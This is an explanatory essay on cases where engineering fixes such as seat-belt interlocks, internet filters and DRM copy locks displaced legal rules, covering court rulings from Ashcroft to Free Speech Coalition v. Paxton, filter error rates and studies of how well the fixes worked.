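# When engineering fixes displaced legal rules and whether they held up

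## What it means for a technical fix to replace a legal rule

A technical fix is a device, design or piece of software meant to prevent a harm without anyone having to obey or enforce a rule. One example is the seat belt interlock, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required on new cars of the 1974 model year from August 1973. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the engine would start only if the driver was seated and the front belts were latched or pulled out more than four inches. No state then required adults to wear a belt, and police did not have to check. Many owners disconnected the device, and Congress ended the requirement in 1974.

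A technical fix displaces a legal rule when a court strikes the rule down, or legislators or officials shelve, delay, narrow or waive it, because they expect the fix to serve the rule's purpose. This has happened often, and examples of such fixes are internet filters, copy locks on music and film, and weakened encryption. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now offer technical fixes too, including watermarks, which are patterns built into content for a detector to find, and training that makes a model decline certain requests.

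Establishing the "because" in that definition requires some record of the decision makers' reasons as well as the order of events. NHTSA's preferred rule in the early 1970s would have required air bags or belts that fastened themselves. According to the Transportation Research Board, technical and political obstacles delayed that rule, and the agency then introduced the interlock to fill the gap. Someone who had only the dates might conclude that the interlock caused the delay.

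Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*. Weinberg argued that social problems exist because many individuals behave badly, and that a law or a campaign has to change each person's behavior, while an engineering project requires far fewer decisions. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) borrowed the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's example of a safer car, which would cut traffic deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than teaching people to drive carefully. His other examples included desalination plants and the hydrogen bomb as a remedy for war. He conceded that such fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that their greatest service may be to buy time.

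### How a fix displaces a rule

Courts replace legal rules with technical fixes most openly. In US free speech law, a statute that restricts speech because of its content must pass a test called strict scrutiny, and it can fail if a less restrictive alternative would achieve the same goal. In *Ashcroft, Attorney General v. American Civil Liberties Union et al* (2004), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices left in place an order blocking a law against commercial web material harmful to minors, chiefly because parents could install filters instead.

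An industry pledge can persuade a legislature or an agency to wait. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, put off judgement on a general online privacy law because it saw signs that internet companies would regulate themselves, as it later told Congress (FTC 1999). A year later its chairman reported that the agency had concluded legislation was still "not appropriate at this time" (Pitofsky 1999). The internet companies' pledge covered business practices as well as software, whereas the promise twenty carmakers had made by March 2016 was only to fit a device, automatic emergency braking, as standard.

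Sometimes a regulation lets manufacturers choose between technical fixes. From January 1972, NHTSA let carmakers install either restraints that automatically protected people in frontal barrier crashes at up to 30 miles an hour, or a buzzer and a warning light. The Transportation Research Board reports that carmakers chose the buzzer and light, with few exceptions.

The remaining route is a licence or exemption granted only if the device is built in. The law blocked in *Ashcroft*, for example, gave websites a defence against conviction if they kept minors out by asking for a credit card or an adult access code, accepting a digital certificate of age, or using any other reasonable measure that available technology allowed. The U.S. Supreme Court warned that cautious publishers may censor themselves rather than risk a trial, because such a defence helps only once a prosecution is under way.

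How a fix comes to replace a rule affects how much legal backing it gets afterwards. Legal backing is law that requires a fix, forbids its bypass or obliges others to honour it. A device required by regulation has some from the start. A device that was only pledged, or a filter that a court only named as the better option, has none unless somebody adds it. The justices in *Ashcroft* gave little weight to the argument that Congress could not compel people to use filters, because it could still encourage their use through schools, libraries and industry. Schrepel (2022), in *Law + Technology*, sorts regulation into law alone, code alone and the two combined, and argues that the combination serves the public better than either alone. Whether that is true of a given device depends on the particular law and on what people do to get round it.

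### Regulating by design

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig gave this subject much of its vocabulary. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) names four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which is the physical world as people find it or have built it. In cyberspace, software and hardware, which he calls code, play the role of architecture. A password page, for example, keeps strangers out much as a locked door would. Law and norms mostly work by threatening a penalty after the act, whereas a wall or a password blocks the act when someone attempts it.

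Lessig thought law could work through code as well as compete with it. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, tax cigarettes, pay for anti-smoking advertisements, or make manufacturers reduce the nicotine, and the last of these works by changing the product. Lessig sketched a similar statute for the internet. Browser makers would have to include a "kids-mode" that signalled to every website that the user was a minor, and websites would have to block harmful material whenever they received the signal. The software change was trivial, and its force would have come from the legal duty on websites.

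In *Regulation by Software*, Grimmelmann (2005) agrees that code regulates but considers the comparison to buildings incomplete. He says software has three defining properties. It is automated, so it makes decisions without human involvement once the programmer has finished. It is immediate, meaning that it prevents the forbidden act and leaves nothing to punish. It is also plastic, because a programmer can implement almost any rule that she can state precisely. Walls and speed bumps share the first two properties but mostly lack the third. A wall could not be as selective as Grimmelmann's hypothetical drinks machine, which refuses to serve any customer who has ever hit or shaken another machine.

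Together these properties push software towards rigid rules. A driver who breaks a traffic law can explain in court that he was rushing someone to hospital, and the judge can take that into account even if the legislature never considered it. A program can respond only to the facts its author thought relevant when she wrote it, and by the time anyone complains, the decision has taken effect. Cars in 1974 had this problem even without sophisticated software. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes weight sensors in the front passenger seat that registered luggage or groceries as an unbelted person, which kept the car from starting. The cars had an override button for malfunctions, but it sometimes failed as well.

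Grimmelmann notes that software's rigidity is attractive where consistency matters most, because it leaves no room for discretion. His other objections to software are harder to see as advantages. Users see which actions a program blocks but may never learn the rule behind the blocking, or that somebody chose it. His example is a media player with no button for saving a stream. People who are content with their own arrangement can often ignore the law, because courts don't act until someone complains, but they have to work around software even if nobody objects. Software also fails abruptly, and attackers can automate their work. Grimmelmann cites the Blaster worm, which tried one attack on machine after machine and may have infected more than a million.

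In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) hold that a norm guides people only while disobeying it is a practical option. They discuss Roger Brownsword's term "technological management", which covers measures that remove that option, such as a golf cart whose satellite positioning keeps it on the designated path. Brownsword regards such a measure as a fact about what is possible, no longer a norm. Ződi and Bódig doubt that code will supersede law and expect a shifting balance between the two.

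Few of the older devices came close to Brownsword's pure case. A buzzer leaves the choice with the driver, and people can still disobey a device that blocks the act outright by disabling it. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, the sociologist Bruno Latour (1992) describes being so irritated at having to behave well that he tells his mechanics to unlink the belt sensor from the ignition. Latour uses the story to make a philosophical point, but many real owners did the same in 1974. Law may then have to return, as Grimmelmann acknowledges in a footnote, because once somebody has evaded the software, only a later penalty is left to deter the next person.

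### Four questions for each case

Even a well-designed fix can protect few people, or protect many for only a short time. Coverage is the share of the relevant people, products or cases in which the fix is present and switched on. A requirement for new cars, for instance, leaves older cars uncovered. Bypass means defeating, disconnecting or going around the fix. Decay is a decline over time in the protection the fix gives, whether through bypass, disuse, neglect or changes in the surrounding technology.

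The seat-belt interlock's effect decayed quickly. A federal survey of 19 cities, summarised by the Transportation Research Board, found that about 67 percent of drivers wore belts in 1974 cars, against 28 percent in 1973 cars that had only a buzzer. A later survey, reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, put belt use in 1974 models at 29.2 percent. The two surveys may have used different methods, so the size of the drop is uncertain. There is little doubt that belt use fell, since the Transportation Research Board also describes it falling as motorists disconnected the system.

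Changes in technology can undo an arrangement that nobody has attacked. In *Problems With Code-Based Regulation*, a student paper from the late 1990s, Kumar gives the example of American radio licensing, which dates from the 1920s and 1930s, when separate frequencies were the only way to prevent interference. Newer receivers could distinguish several signals on one frequency, which weakened the reason for the scheme, but the companies that held licences kept defending it.

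Four questions make such different devices comparable:

1. Which legal rule was in prospect, and who held it back?
2. What did the device do, and to whom?
3. How did the protection change over the years?
4. What did the law do next?

The last question, which follows from Weinberg's remark about buying time, is what anyone did with that time. Legislators may give the fix legal backing or withdraw that backing. In 1974 Congress even let drivers and dealers remove interlocks already installed. Or there may be a return of the rule, meaning that the displaced rule or one like it is later adopted. The requirement for automatic restraints came back in 1984, and Congress eventually made air bags mandatory.

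### The missing comparison

The third question is the hardest to answer because, once officials shelve a rule, nobody can observe what it would have achieved. The braking pledge shows how much the comparison then depends on guesswork. NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than a formal regulation could. IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, calculated that those three years would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. NHTSA records that the two bodies brokered the deal, and both figures depend on the timetable of a regulation that did not exist. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, saw the pledge's timetable as a delay, and said in PBS's *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* that the long lead time was "all about the auto companies saving money".

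Courts deal with the missing comparison by assigning one side the burden of proof. In *Ashcroft* the government had to prove that filters would be less effective than the statute, and it had not done so. The U.S. Supreme Court said that filters might well work better, citing the findings of a commission that Congress had set up. It also acknowledged that there was a serious gap in the evidence on their effectiveness and that the factual findings were already five years old. The ruling is weak evidence that filters protected children, since the justices could reach it without settling that question.

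The effect of a law passed late gives some idea of what it might have done earlier. Observed belt use in the United States rose from 14 percent in 1984, when New York passed the first state belt law, to 62 percent in 1992, by which time 42 states and the District of Columbia had one, according to the Transportation Research Board. A law in 1974 might not have produced the same gains, because belt designs were still immature and much of the public doubted that belts helped. It could have met the same anger as the interlock. A device should also be compared with the law a state would really have had, and it may look better beside that law than beside a perfectly enforced one. In 2002, belt use was 80 percent in states where police could stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt, and 69 percent in the remaining states, nearly all of which had a law that police could enforce only after stopping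 the driver for something else.

The surviving record also overrepresents failures. A car that will not start because there is shopping on the seat produces complaints, a vote in Congress and decades of commentary, whereas an injury that a device prevents leaves no record. NHTSA used a statistical model to estimate that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The total includes equipment that manufacturers fitted before any standard required it, improvements that no standard ever required, and seat belts, which help only the people who fasten them. It does not separate out devices that replaced a rule. The estimate is therefore poor evidence of how often a fix made a rule unnecessary, although it is good evidence that some fixes succeed unnoticed.

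A technical fix can also fail without provoking much opposition. After Congress ended the interlock requirement, NHTSA required only a warning light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. In the mid-1970s, researchers watched drivers leave the Phoenix airport in rental cars. They found that 13.1 percent wore lap and shoulder belts in cars with the eight-second version, compared with 12.8 percent in cars with no reminder, a negligible difference. The chime annoyed hardly anyone, and the Transportation Research Board found the requirement still in force in 2004.

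## Content filters in place of limits on online speech

An internet filter is software that checks the pages a user requests and blocks some of them. In the United States, Congress twice made it a crime to publish certain sexual material online where children could see it. Courts stopped both laws, partly because there were less restrictive ways to protect children, above all filters that parents could install. Because judges publish their reasons, it is easier here than in most other cases to show that an engineering fix displaced a legal rule.

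### How a filter decides

The simplest filters block addresses that appear on a list. In 2002 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania examined the filters that public libraries were using. Each compared the address a patron requested with a control list. Three of the companies had lists of between 200,000 and 600,000 addresses. The companies sorted the addresses into 30 to 40 categories, such as gambling or nudity, and the library chose which categories to block.

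Compiling the list was the hard part. Companies gathered addresses from search engines, web directories, newly registered domain names and their customers' logs. Staffs of between eight and a few dozen people reviewed them, while the web grew by about 1.5 million pages a day. To save time, reviewers often classified a whole site by its home page or by one feature. One product put every page of the magazine Salon under "Sex, Profanity" because Salon ran a regular column on sexual issues. The lists also went out of date because companies seldom rechecked an address after classifying it. Some sites, including translation services and search engines' stored copies, could display a listed page under a different address. Companies often blocked those sites too, blocking a great many harmless pages as a result.

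Keywords and statistical classifiers helped with the sorting. A developer trains a classifier on pages that people have already sorted, and the program adjusts the weight of each word or phrase until the weights separate the groups well. It can then estimate the probability that a new page belongs in a category. AI companies now also use classifiers to screen their models' output. By 2006 some home filters analysed pages when a user requested them, counting "breast" against a page when it appeared with "sexy" but not with "chicken" or "cancer". Filters still handled pictures poorly. None of the companies questioned in the library case used image recognition, and Justice Stephen Breyer observed in *Ashcroft* that the software could not tell an obscene picture from the Venus de Milo without accompanying words.

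Another approach was the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS), a mid-1990s standard that let publishers or outside rating services label pages in a form software could read. Parents could then set the browser to block anything rated above a chosen level. PICS depended on someone labelling the pages, because the software could only block all unlabelled pages or admit them all. Lessig's "kids-mode" instead had the browser label the user.

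### Two kinds of error

A filter underblocks when it lets through material it should have stopped, and overblocks when it stops material it should have let through. Reducing one error usually increases the other. The Pennsylvania court pointed out that a filter that admitted only the Sesame Street website would never underblock, and that one that blocked only a single pornographic site would never overblock.

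How much overblocking matters depends on the base rate, the share of all pages that are sexually explicit. Evidence at a 2006 trial put it at a little over 1 percent of the web. Suppose a filter examines 100,000 random pages, of which 1,000 are explicit, and blocks 95 percent of the explicit pages and 5 percent of the others.

| | Blocked | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pages | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
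| Other pages | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

The filter correctly classifies about 95 percent of the pages it is meant to block and about 95 percent of harmless pages, yet 84 percent of the pages it blocks are harmless. Even if it blocked only half a percent of harmless pages, about a third of its blocks would be mistakes. Users do not request pages at random, so the proportion in practice may be very different. An expert for the government estimated that between 5 and 15 percent of the sites blocked in three public libraries were wrongly blocked. The court considered those figures too low, partly because patrons knew about the filters and may have avoided borderline sites.

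The same expert reported that only about 1 percent of the sites the filters let through should have been blocked, but the court objected to how he calculated that rate. It gave the example of 1,010 sites, ten of them pornographic, and a filter that misses two of the ten. Dividing the two misses by the ten pornographic sites gives an underblocking rate of 20 percent. The expert's method would divide the two misses by all 1,002 sites that got through, which gives 0.2 percent. A parent who wants to know how much pornography a filter stops needs the 20 percent figure.

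### The first laws fall

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to knowingly send or display "indecent" or "patently offensive" material to anyone under 18. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) describes how the Supreme Court struck down those provisions a year later in *Reno v. ACLU*. Publishers could avoid conviction by checking ages, but the Court accepted that most noncommercial publishers could not afford to, and it saw no evidence that the available checks kept out minors posing as adults. It also held that less restrictive alternatives were available.

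The telecommunications law that contained the Communications Decency Act also required manufacturers to build a V-chip into new television sets. The V-chip is a circuit that reads the rating broadcast with each programme and blocks programmes rated above the level a parent has set. The requirement gave the chip legal backing that web filters lacked, but it still protected only children whose parents switched it on.

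For cable television, the same law included both a technical fix and a legal restriction. Section 504 required cable companies to fully block any channel for free if a subscriber asked. Section 505 dealt with "signal bleed", the sound and pictures that leaked through imperfect scrambling. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, section 505 confined channels devoted mainly to sexual programmes to the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. A court order suspended section 505 for more than a year, leaving blocking on request as the only protection. Between March 1996 and May 1997, fewer than 0.5 percent of cable subscribers requested blocking.

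The only figure for actual use of blocking on request was below 1 percent. This could mean that the alternative had failed, that few families were troubled by signal bleed, or that few had heard of the offer. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down section 505 because the government had not shown that blocking on request would protect children less well. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that courts should not presume that fully informed parents will fail to act. The ruling left open how many parents would act if informed.

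### Filters against the Child Online Protection Act

Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), the law at issue in *Ashcroft*. COPA defined "harmful to minors" by adapting the legal test for obscenity, and violators faced up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine.

Kennedy's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court preferred filters because they were less restrictive and might also work better. They were less restrictive because they worked at the receiving end. An adult without children never had to identify himself to a website, a parent could switch the filter off, and no publisher risked prison. On effectiveness, one witness had estimated that 40 percent of the harmful material came from abroad, where COPA would have had little force, and a filter could block foreign pages as easily as American ones. Filters could also cover email, and age checks might not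 stop a minor who had a credit card. Kennedy cited effectiveness scores from the commission that Congress had set up: 7.4 for filters run by an internet provider, 6.5 for filters on a home computer, 5.9 for adult identity checks and 5.5 for credit card checks. These scores were the commission's ratings, not measurements of how many children each method protected.

Breyer, in a dissent that two other justices joined, replied that filters were already part of the status quo. Parents could buy them when Congress passed COPA, yet children were still seeing pornography. He thought the proper comparison was between filters alone and filters combined with age checks. In his view, filters alone let some pornography through, cost about $40, blocked a good deal of valuable material, and depended on parents being able to decide where their children went online and enforce the decision. He noted that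 at least five million children were at home without supervision each week, and that many others spent their afternoons with friends whose parents might be more lenient. He also argued that the law would still make a difference if it reached only the 60 percent of the material that did not come from foreign sites.

Kennedy objected that Breyer's comparison would justify almost any restriction, since nearly every restriction adds something to the status quo. He also denied that filters were wholly part of the status quo, because Congress could do more to promote them. Breyer answered that enough public money could make almost any alternative work in theory. The government might give every family a free computer with a filter, but he did not think the Constitution required the government to disprove such "magic solutions".

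*Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives* (2004), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, sided with Breyer, arguing that if the law and filters together shield more children than filters alone, the law is necessary for the extra protection. A federal appeals court later disagreed, in a ruling quoted in Library Journal's *Appeals Court Says Child Online Protection Act is Unconstitutional*. The judges compared filters to a belt and COPA to suspenders, and said that if the belt works at least as well, the government cannot prosecute people for going without suspenders. The comparison is persuasive for children whose computers have filters, but Breyer's point about supervision was that millions of children were without filters for part of the week.

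### The trial and the end of COPA

The justices had sent the case back so that both sides could update their evidence. Stanford CIS (2008), an internet law centre, reports that in 2007 the trial court found filters both less restrictive and more effective than COPA, and permanently barred the government from enforcing the law. The ACLU, which had brought the case, quoted Judge Lowell Reed as saying that even the government's own study showed all but the worst filters to be "far more effective" than COPA would be.

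Reed accepted expert testimony that filters generally blocked about 95 percent of sexually explicit material. In the government's tests, filters caught between 87 and 99 percent of the explicit pages that came up in the most popular searches. Among explicit pages drawn at random from search engine indexes, the best filter caught 91 percent and the worst caught 40 percent. Filter companies concentrated on popular sites, so the results for popular searches were probably closer to what a child would encounter.

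COPA's remedy looked weak compared with filters. Reed found no product that could reliably establish a visitor's age over the internet. Card companies forbade websites to treat a payment card as proof of age, and many minors had access to cards. Data-checking services could confirm that a name and address belonged to an adult, but could not detect whether a child had typed them in. About half of sexually explicit sites were foreign by then.

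Reed's 95 percent figure applies when a filter is installed and running. That was seldom possible on phones, because American mobile carriers offered little beyond a short list of approved sites or the option of cutting off internet access. Carriers were asking for bids to supply proper filters, so the gap may have looked temporary at the time of the ruling, three months before the first iPhone went on sale.

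An appeals court upheld Reed's decision in July 2008. Balkinization's *end of copa saga* (2009) records that the Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, ending ten years of litigation over COPA, which never took effect.

### Filters with legal backing

Congress required filters mainly in public libraries. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 made them a condition of certain federal funds. A federal court in Pennsylvania held the condition unconstitutional in 2002 because filters blocked so much lawful speech, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling a year later.

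Patrons could ask a librarian to unblock a page, but hardly any did. One county library received about six requests a year, and another had received fewer than ten since 1999. The trial judges still found substantial overblocking in those libraries, and they believed witnesses who had been too embarrassed to ask, including a man who wanted to research cosmetic surgery for his mother after her breast cancer diagnosis. When asking takes effort or courage, a small number of requests is poor evidence that few people need access, and the same reasoning applies to cable subscribers.

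According to *Adolescent Pornography Use and Dating Violence*, a study of urban teenagers, 24 states had their own laws by June 2015 requiring public schools and libraries to use filters. Some of those laws covered only the institution's computers and not students' phones. One in ten of the teenagers in the study said they had watched pornography at school. The laws ensured that filters covered the computers legislators had in mind, but students increasingly carried their own devices.

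### Texas and the return of the rule

In 2023 Texas passed a law requiring commercial websites to check that each visitor is at least 18 if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The sites must use a government identity document or "transactional data", such as job or mortgage records. An age check is a technical device, but here the law requires it, and the state can seek up to $10,000 for each day of violation and up to $250,000 more if a minor gets through.

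A federal trial judge followed *Ashcroft* and blocked the law under strict scrutiny, holding that Texas had less restrictive options, such as encouraging parents to install filters. An appeals court disagreed and applied the most lenient test. On 27 June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law six to three under intermediate scrutiny, which falls between those two tests. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not be the least restrictive means available.

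The filter argument failed because the Court applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority, Texas could prefer age checks even if filters were equally or more effective. He reasoned that states may keep material that is obscene for children from them, even if adults have a right to it. That power includes the ordinary means of exercising it, such as asking for proof of age, which is already done for alcohol and for pornography sold in shops. Adults therefore have no right to see the material without proving their age, and he concluded that the law burdens them only incidentally, which calls for intermediate scrutiny. He distinguished COPA as a ban on publication, because a website could raise its age checks only as a defence after it had been charged.

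Thomas also described how much had changed. The facts in *Ashcroft* dated from 1999, when two in five American households had internet access, mostly through a slow telephone connection. By 2024, 95 percent of American teenagers had access to a smartphone. Pornhub alone had published 1.36 million hours of new video in 2019. Thomas himself had joined Kennedy's majority in 2004. The chairman of the Free Speech Coalition, the pornography industry's trade association, told Congress in 1998 that the age checks then under discussion were "effective and appropriate", a statement Breyer quoted in *Ashcroft*, but in 2025 the association was the lead challenger.

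Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting for three justices, thought the Texas law might well survive strict scrutiny, because everyone agreed that keeping children away from pornography online was difficult. She did not claim that filters were good enough, but she objected that Texas no longer had to show that its law met the test. The Court had applied strict scrutiny to four similar laws, and she considered the majority's reason for departing from it circular, since it defined adults' rights as already including the burden they were challenging. Changes in technology could affect how a law fared under strict scrutiny, she wrote, but gave no reason to abandon the test. Under the majority's approach, a state could reject a method that protected children better and interfered less with adults.

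By then at least 21 other states had similar laws. Two months later, the Congressional Research Service reported that a federal appeals court had already directed a ruling in Indiana's favour on a nearly identical law, and that a bill in Congress would impose age checks nationwide.

The decision did not require Texas to prove that age checks reduce how much pornography children see, and the checks are likely to leave gaps. The law exempts search engines, and it does not cover a social media site if less than a third of the site's material is harmful to minors. Foreign sites may ignore the law, and users can get around it with software that routes their connection through another state or country. Fewer visits to the sites that comply would therefore not show that children were seeing less pornography, because a teenager turned away from one site can go to another.

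### Filters in British homes

In Britain, ministers relied on filters without a court pushing them to. In 2013 the largest internet providers agreed with the government to offer every household a filter on its connection. Przybylski and Nash report in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* that by 2018 filters also covered mobile phones and were on by default for new internet subscribers. The policy was close to what Kennedy had imagined when he wrote that government could promote filters, so it offers a test of his expectation.

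Coverage was much better than under a purely voluntary system, but far from complete. Przybylski and Nash surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their caregivers. Of the caregivers, 48.8 percent said they used their provider's filters, 45.9 percent said they did not, and the rest did not know. In a 2010 survey of European families, the share using filters was 23 percent. Some British parents may have had a filter running without realising it.

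The researchers then examined whether the filters made a difference, starting with the European data, which had 13,176 usable pairs of caregivers and children aged 11 to 16. Among children without a filter, 23 percent had seen some kind of sexual image online in the past year, compared with 16 percent of children with one. The unrounded gap of 6.7 percentage points means that 15 households would have to use a filter to spare one child (1 ÷ 0.067). For particular kinds of material, the number ranged from 17 households for nudity to 77 for violent sex. The researchers had decided that if the number was above ten, the effect was too weak to be of practical use.

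The researchers registered their hypotheses for the British survey in advance, and it did not show the small benefit found earlier. About 39 percent of the teenagers had seen sexual images in the previous six months, whether or not their home used a filter. Fourteen percent of teenagers in homes with filters had seen violent pornography, compared with 7 percent in homes without them.

Przybylski and Nash call this conclusive evidence that filters did not protect young people, but the study's design does not support so strong a claim. Filters were not assigned to families at random, and parents may have installed one because they already suspected a problem. That could hide a real benefit and might explain the odd result for violent pornography. The questions also covered nudity in films or health advice, which a filter might rightly let through. With about a thousand families, the margin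 of error on the 39 percent comparison is roughly six percentage points. The survey is therefore evidence against a large benefit, such as the ten-point reduction the researchers had hoped for, but cannot exclude a small one.

These results are compatible with Reed's 95 percent. If a filter misses one explicit page in twenty, and each miss is independent of the others, a teenager who tries 14 such pages has about an even chance of seeing at least one. The survey would count that teenager as exposed, even though the filter blocked most of the pages. Teenagers also see explicit material on friends' phones and in apps that a home filter does not check. A filter may therefore reduce how much of this material a teenager sees without preventing exposure entirely, and these surveys could not detect that reduction.

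The protection may also have weakened between 2010 and 2018 as teenagers moved to smartphones, but the two surveys covered different countries, ages and periods, so comparing them cannot establish this. Britain also turned to legislation to supplement filters. Parliament voted in 2017 to require age checks on pornographic sites, but ministers abandoned the requirement in 2019 before it took effect. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services that carry pornography to check ages.

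### Why the rule came back

In the United States, the return of the rule is better explained by a change in the courts than by a change in politics or the failure of filters. Lawmakers wanted a rule from the start. Congress legislated in 1996 and again in 1998, before anyone could say how filters would perform over the years, and the Texas sponsors later made much the same complaint as Congress, that children could reach pornography too easily. As late as 2023, a trial judge blocked the Texas law by pointing to filters, and the law survived because higher courts chose another test. The majority was willing to assume that filters worked at least as well as age checks, so their failure cannot have been the legal ground for the decision.

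It may still have influenced the justices. Thomas describes a world of smartphones and video libraries, where a filter on the family computer covers much less of a child's life than it did in 1999. The weakness of filters also helps explain why state legislators were still asking for a rule 25 years after *Reno*. In the Texas legislature, only one member voted against it.

The British case separates the two explanations better, because no British court had blocked age checks. Ministers could have asked for them in 2013 but chose filters instead. Parliament first voted for age checks a year before Przybylski and Nash published their results, so their study cannot have prompted the vote. The timing was political, but filters had at least not protected children well enough to end the demand for a law.

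Under Kagan's approach, Texas would have had to show the American courts that filters protect children less well than age checks do. The British survey would have provided some evidence on filters, but Texas would also have needed comparable evidence on age checks, which it did not have to produce under the majority's test.

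## Copy protection in place of copyright rules

Digital rights management (DRM) is software or hardware that limits what customers can do with a song, film, book or game after they have paid for it. Unlike internet filters, which parents choose to install, DRM serves the seller, and many customers would rather not have it. Record companies and film studios turned to DRM in the late 1990s, when computers had made perfect copies almost free and suing individual copiers was slow and unpopular.

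Copyright law lets people make some copies without permission, but a copy lock allows only what the seller has programmed. Locks therefore began to override the copying exceptions without any legislature deciding to repeal them. Many people also expected locks to end the need for the levies that most European countries charge on copying equipment to compensate authors for copies made at home. A 2001 European Union directive provided for locks to reduce these levies, but most countries still charge them.

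### How a copy lock works

The seller encrypts the file, which makes it unreadable without a key. The customer opens it with a licensed player, an app or device whose maker has agreed to enforce the seller's conditions. In a typical online system, the player identifies itself to a server, which returns the key and a list of permissions, such as playing the file on five devices or for 48 hours. *Digital Rights Management and the Rights of End-Users* (Samartzi, 2013) describes the usual components: a secure container for the work, a machine-readable language for the permissions, methods of authenticating people and devices, and often a watermark for tracing leaked copies. The player decrypts the work as it plays and is designed to keep the key and the decrypted file out of the customer's reach.

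DRM's weakness is that the customer's own machine must have both the encrypted film and the key to play it. Ordinary encryption protects a message from outsiders while it travels between two people who trust each other, but with DRM the intended recipient is also the person most likely to attack the system. Engineers can hide the key in a tamper-resistant chip or disguise the code that uses it, which makes an attack harder but not impossible. The film must also leave the machine as visible pictures and audible sound, so someone can always record it again.

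A lock on a popular work also has to withstand every buyer. Once one skilled person removes it, others can download the unlocked file without any skill. In 1999, for example, programmers obtained a key from a DVD player program whose maker had hidden it poorly, and software for decrypting DVDs soon spread across the internet.

### Fixed permissions in place of flexible exceptions

American copyright law allows some copying as fair use. To decide whether a copy was fair, a court considers its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the person took and the effect on the market for the original. *Legal and technical standards in digital rights management technology* (Burk, 2005) treats DRM as a substitute for flexible tests like this one, which judges apply to the facts after the copying has happened. DRM has the rigidity that Grimmelmann described, because it can count copies but cannot detect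 whether a student wants a film clip for an essay or for a pirate website.

Locks also let sellers avoid copyright rules that were already clear. Under the first sale doctrine, someone who buys a book or disc may resell it or give it away. Burk describes DVDs made of a polymer that darkened on contact with air, so that a player could no longer read them after a day or two. A studio could sell these discs cheaply to people who wanted to see a film once, and charge more for a permanent copy, without worrying that the cheap discs would be resold. Companies had tried to restrict resale through licence terms inside the packaging, but American courts were often reluctant to enforce them, and the darkening disc worked without court enforcement.

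Copy protection displaced fair use and first sale in a looser sense than if a court had struck them down, since both remained in the statute. But these exceptions lost much of their practical value for locked works once legislators made it illegal to break a lock, often even for a lawful purpose.

### Laws to protect the locks

Congress first required a copy-control device in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies feared digital tape recorders, which could make a perfect copy of a compact disc and then perfect copies of the copy. The Act required digital audio recorders to include a circuit that read a code in each recording. Consumers could copy an original disc as often as they liked, but the circuit marked those copies and blocked further copying from them. The Act also set two legal rules, barring copyright suits against consumers for noncommercial home recording and imposing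 a small royalty on recorders and blank media.

The requirement became obsolete, though hardly anyone had to defeat the circuit. In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia* that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player. The Rio copied music from a computer's hard drive, and neither the drive nor the computer counted as a digital audio recorder. People then moved their music to computers and portable players like the Rio. The Act is still in force, but the international confederation of authors' societies CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* classes it among early laws tied to the copying media of their day.

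The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 was broader because it protected whatever locks companies chose to use. It prohibits circumventing a lock that controls access to a work, and making or selling tools designed mainly to circumvent locks on access or copying. Fair use is not a general defence. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had published the DVD decryption program, reasoning that fair use does not guarantee anyone a copy in the format or by the method they prefer.

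Congress anticipated that locks would block some legitimate uses. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumventing access controls. This restores some of the flexibility that locks remove, but slowly and one category at a time. Exemptions expire unless the Librarian renews them, and they do not legalise the sale of tools, so a person may have the right to break a lock but no lawful way to get the tools to do it. In 2012 the Librarian declined to continue an exemption for unlocking newly bought mobile phones for use on another network, and Congress restored it by law in 2014. The ban was written for films and music, but by 2024 it had spread so far that the exemptions covered repairing commercial food equipment such as ice cream machines.

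The EU's 2001 copyright directive also required member states to protect digital locks against circumvention. Governments had to make sure that people could still benefit from certain exceptions if copyright owners did not arrange this voluntarily. However, *The Levy Runs Dry* (Poort and Quintais, 2013) explains that governments could not step in to protect private copying when a company supplied the work online, on demand and under agreed contract terms. Most people now get their films and music this way. Samartzi proposed giving users a right to break locks themselves for lawful personal uses.

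The broadcast flag was a marker in a digital television signal indicating that viewers should not redistribute the programme over the internet. It depended almost entirely on law, because the broadcast itself was not encrypted and a receiver could ignore the flag. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) therefore ordered manufacturers to make receivers that obeyed it, starting in July 2005. In May 2005 a federal appeals court struck down the order in *American Library Association v. FCC*. The court held that Congress had given the agency authority over the transmission of broadcasts but not over what a device does with a programme after receiving it.

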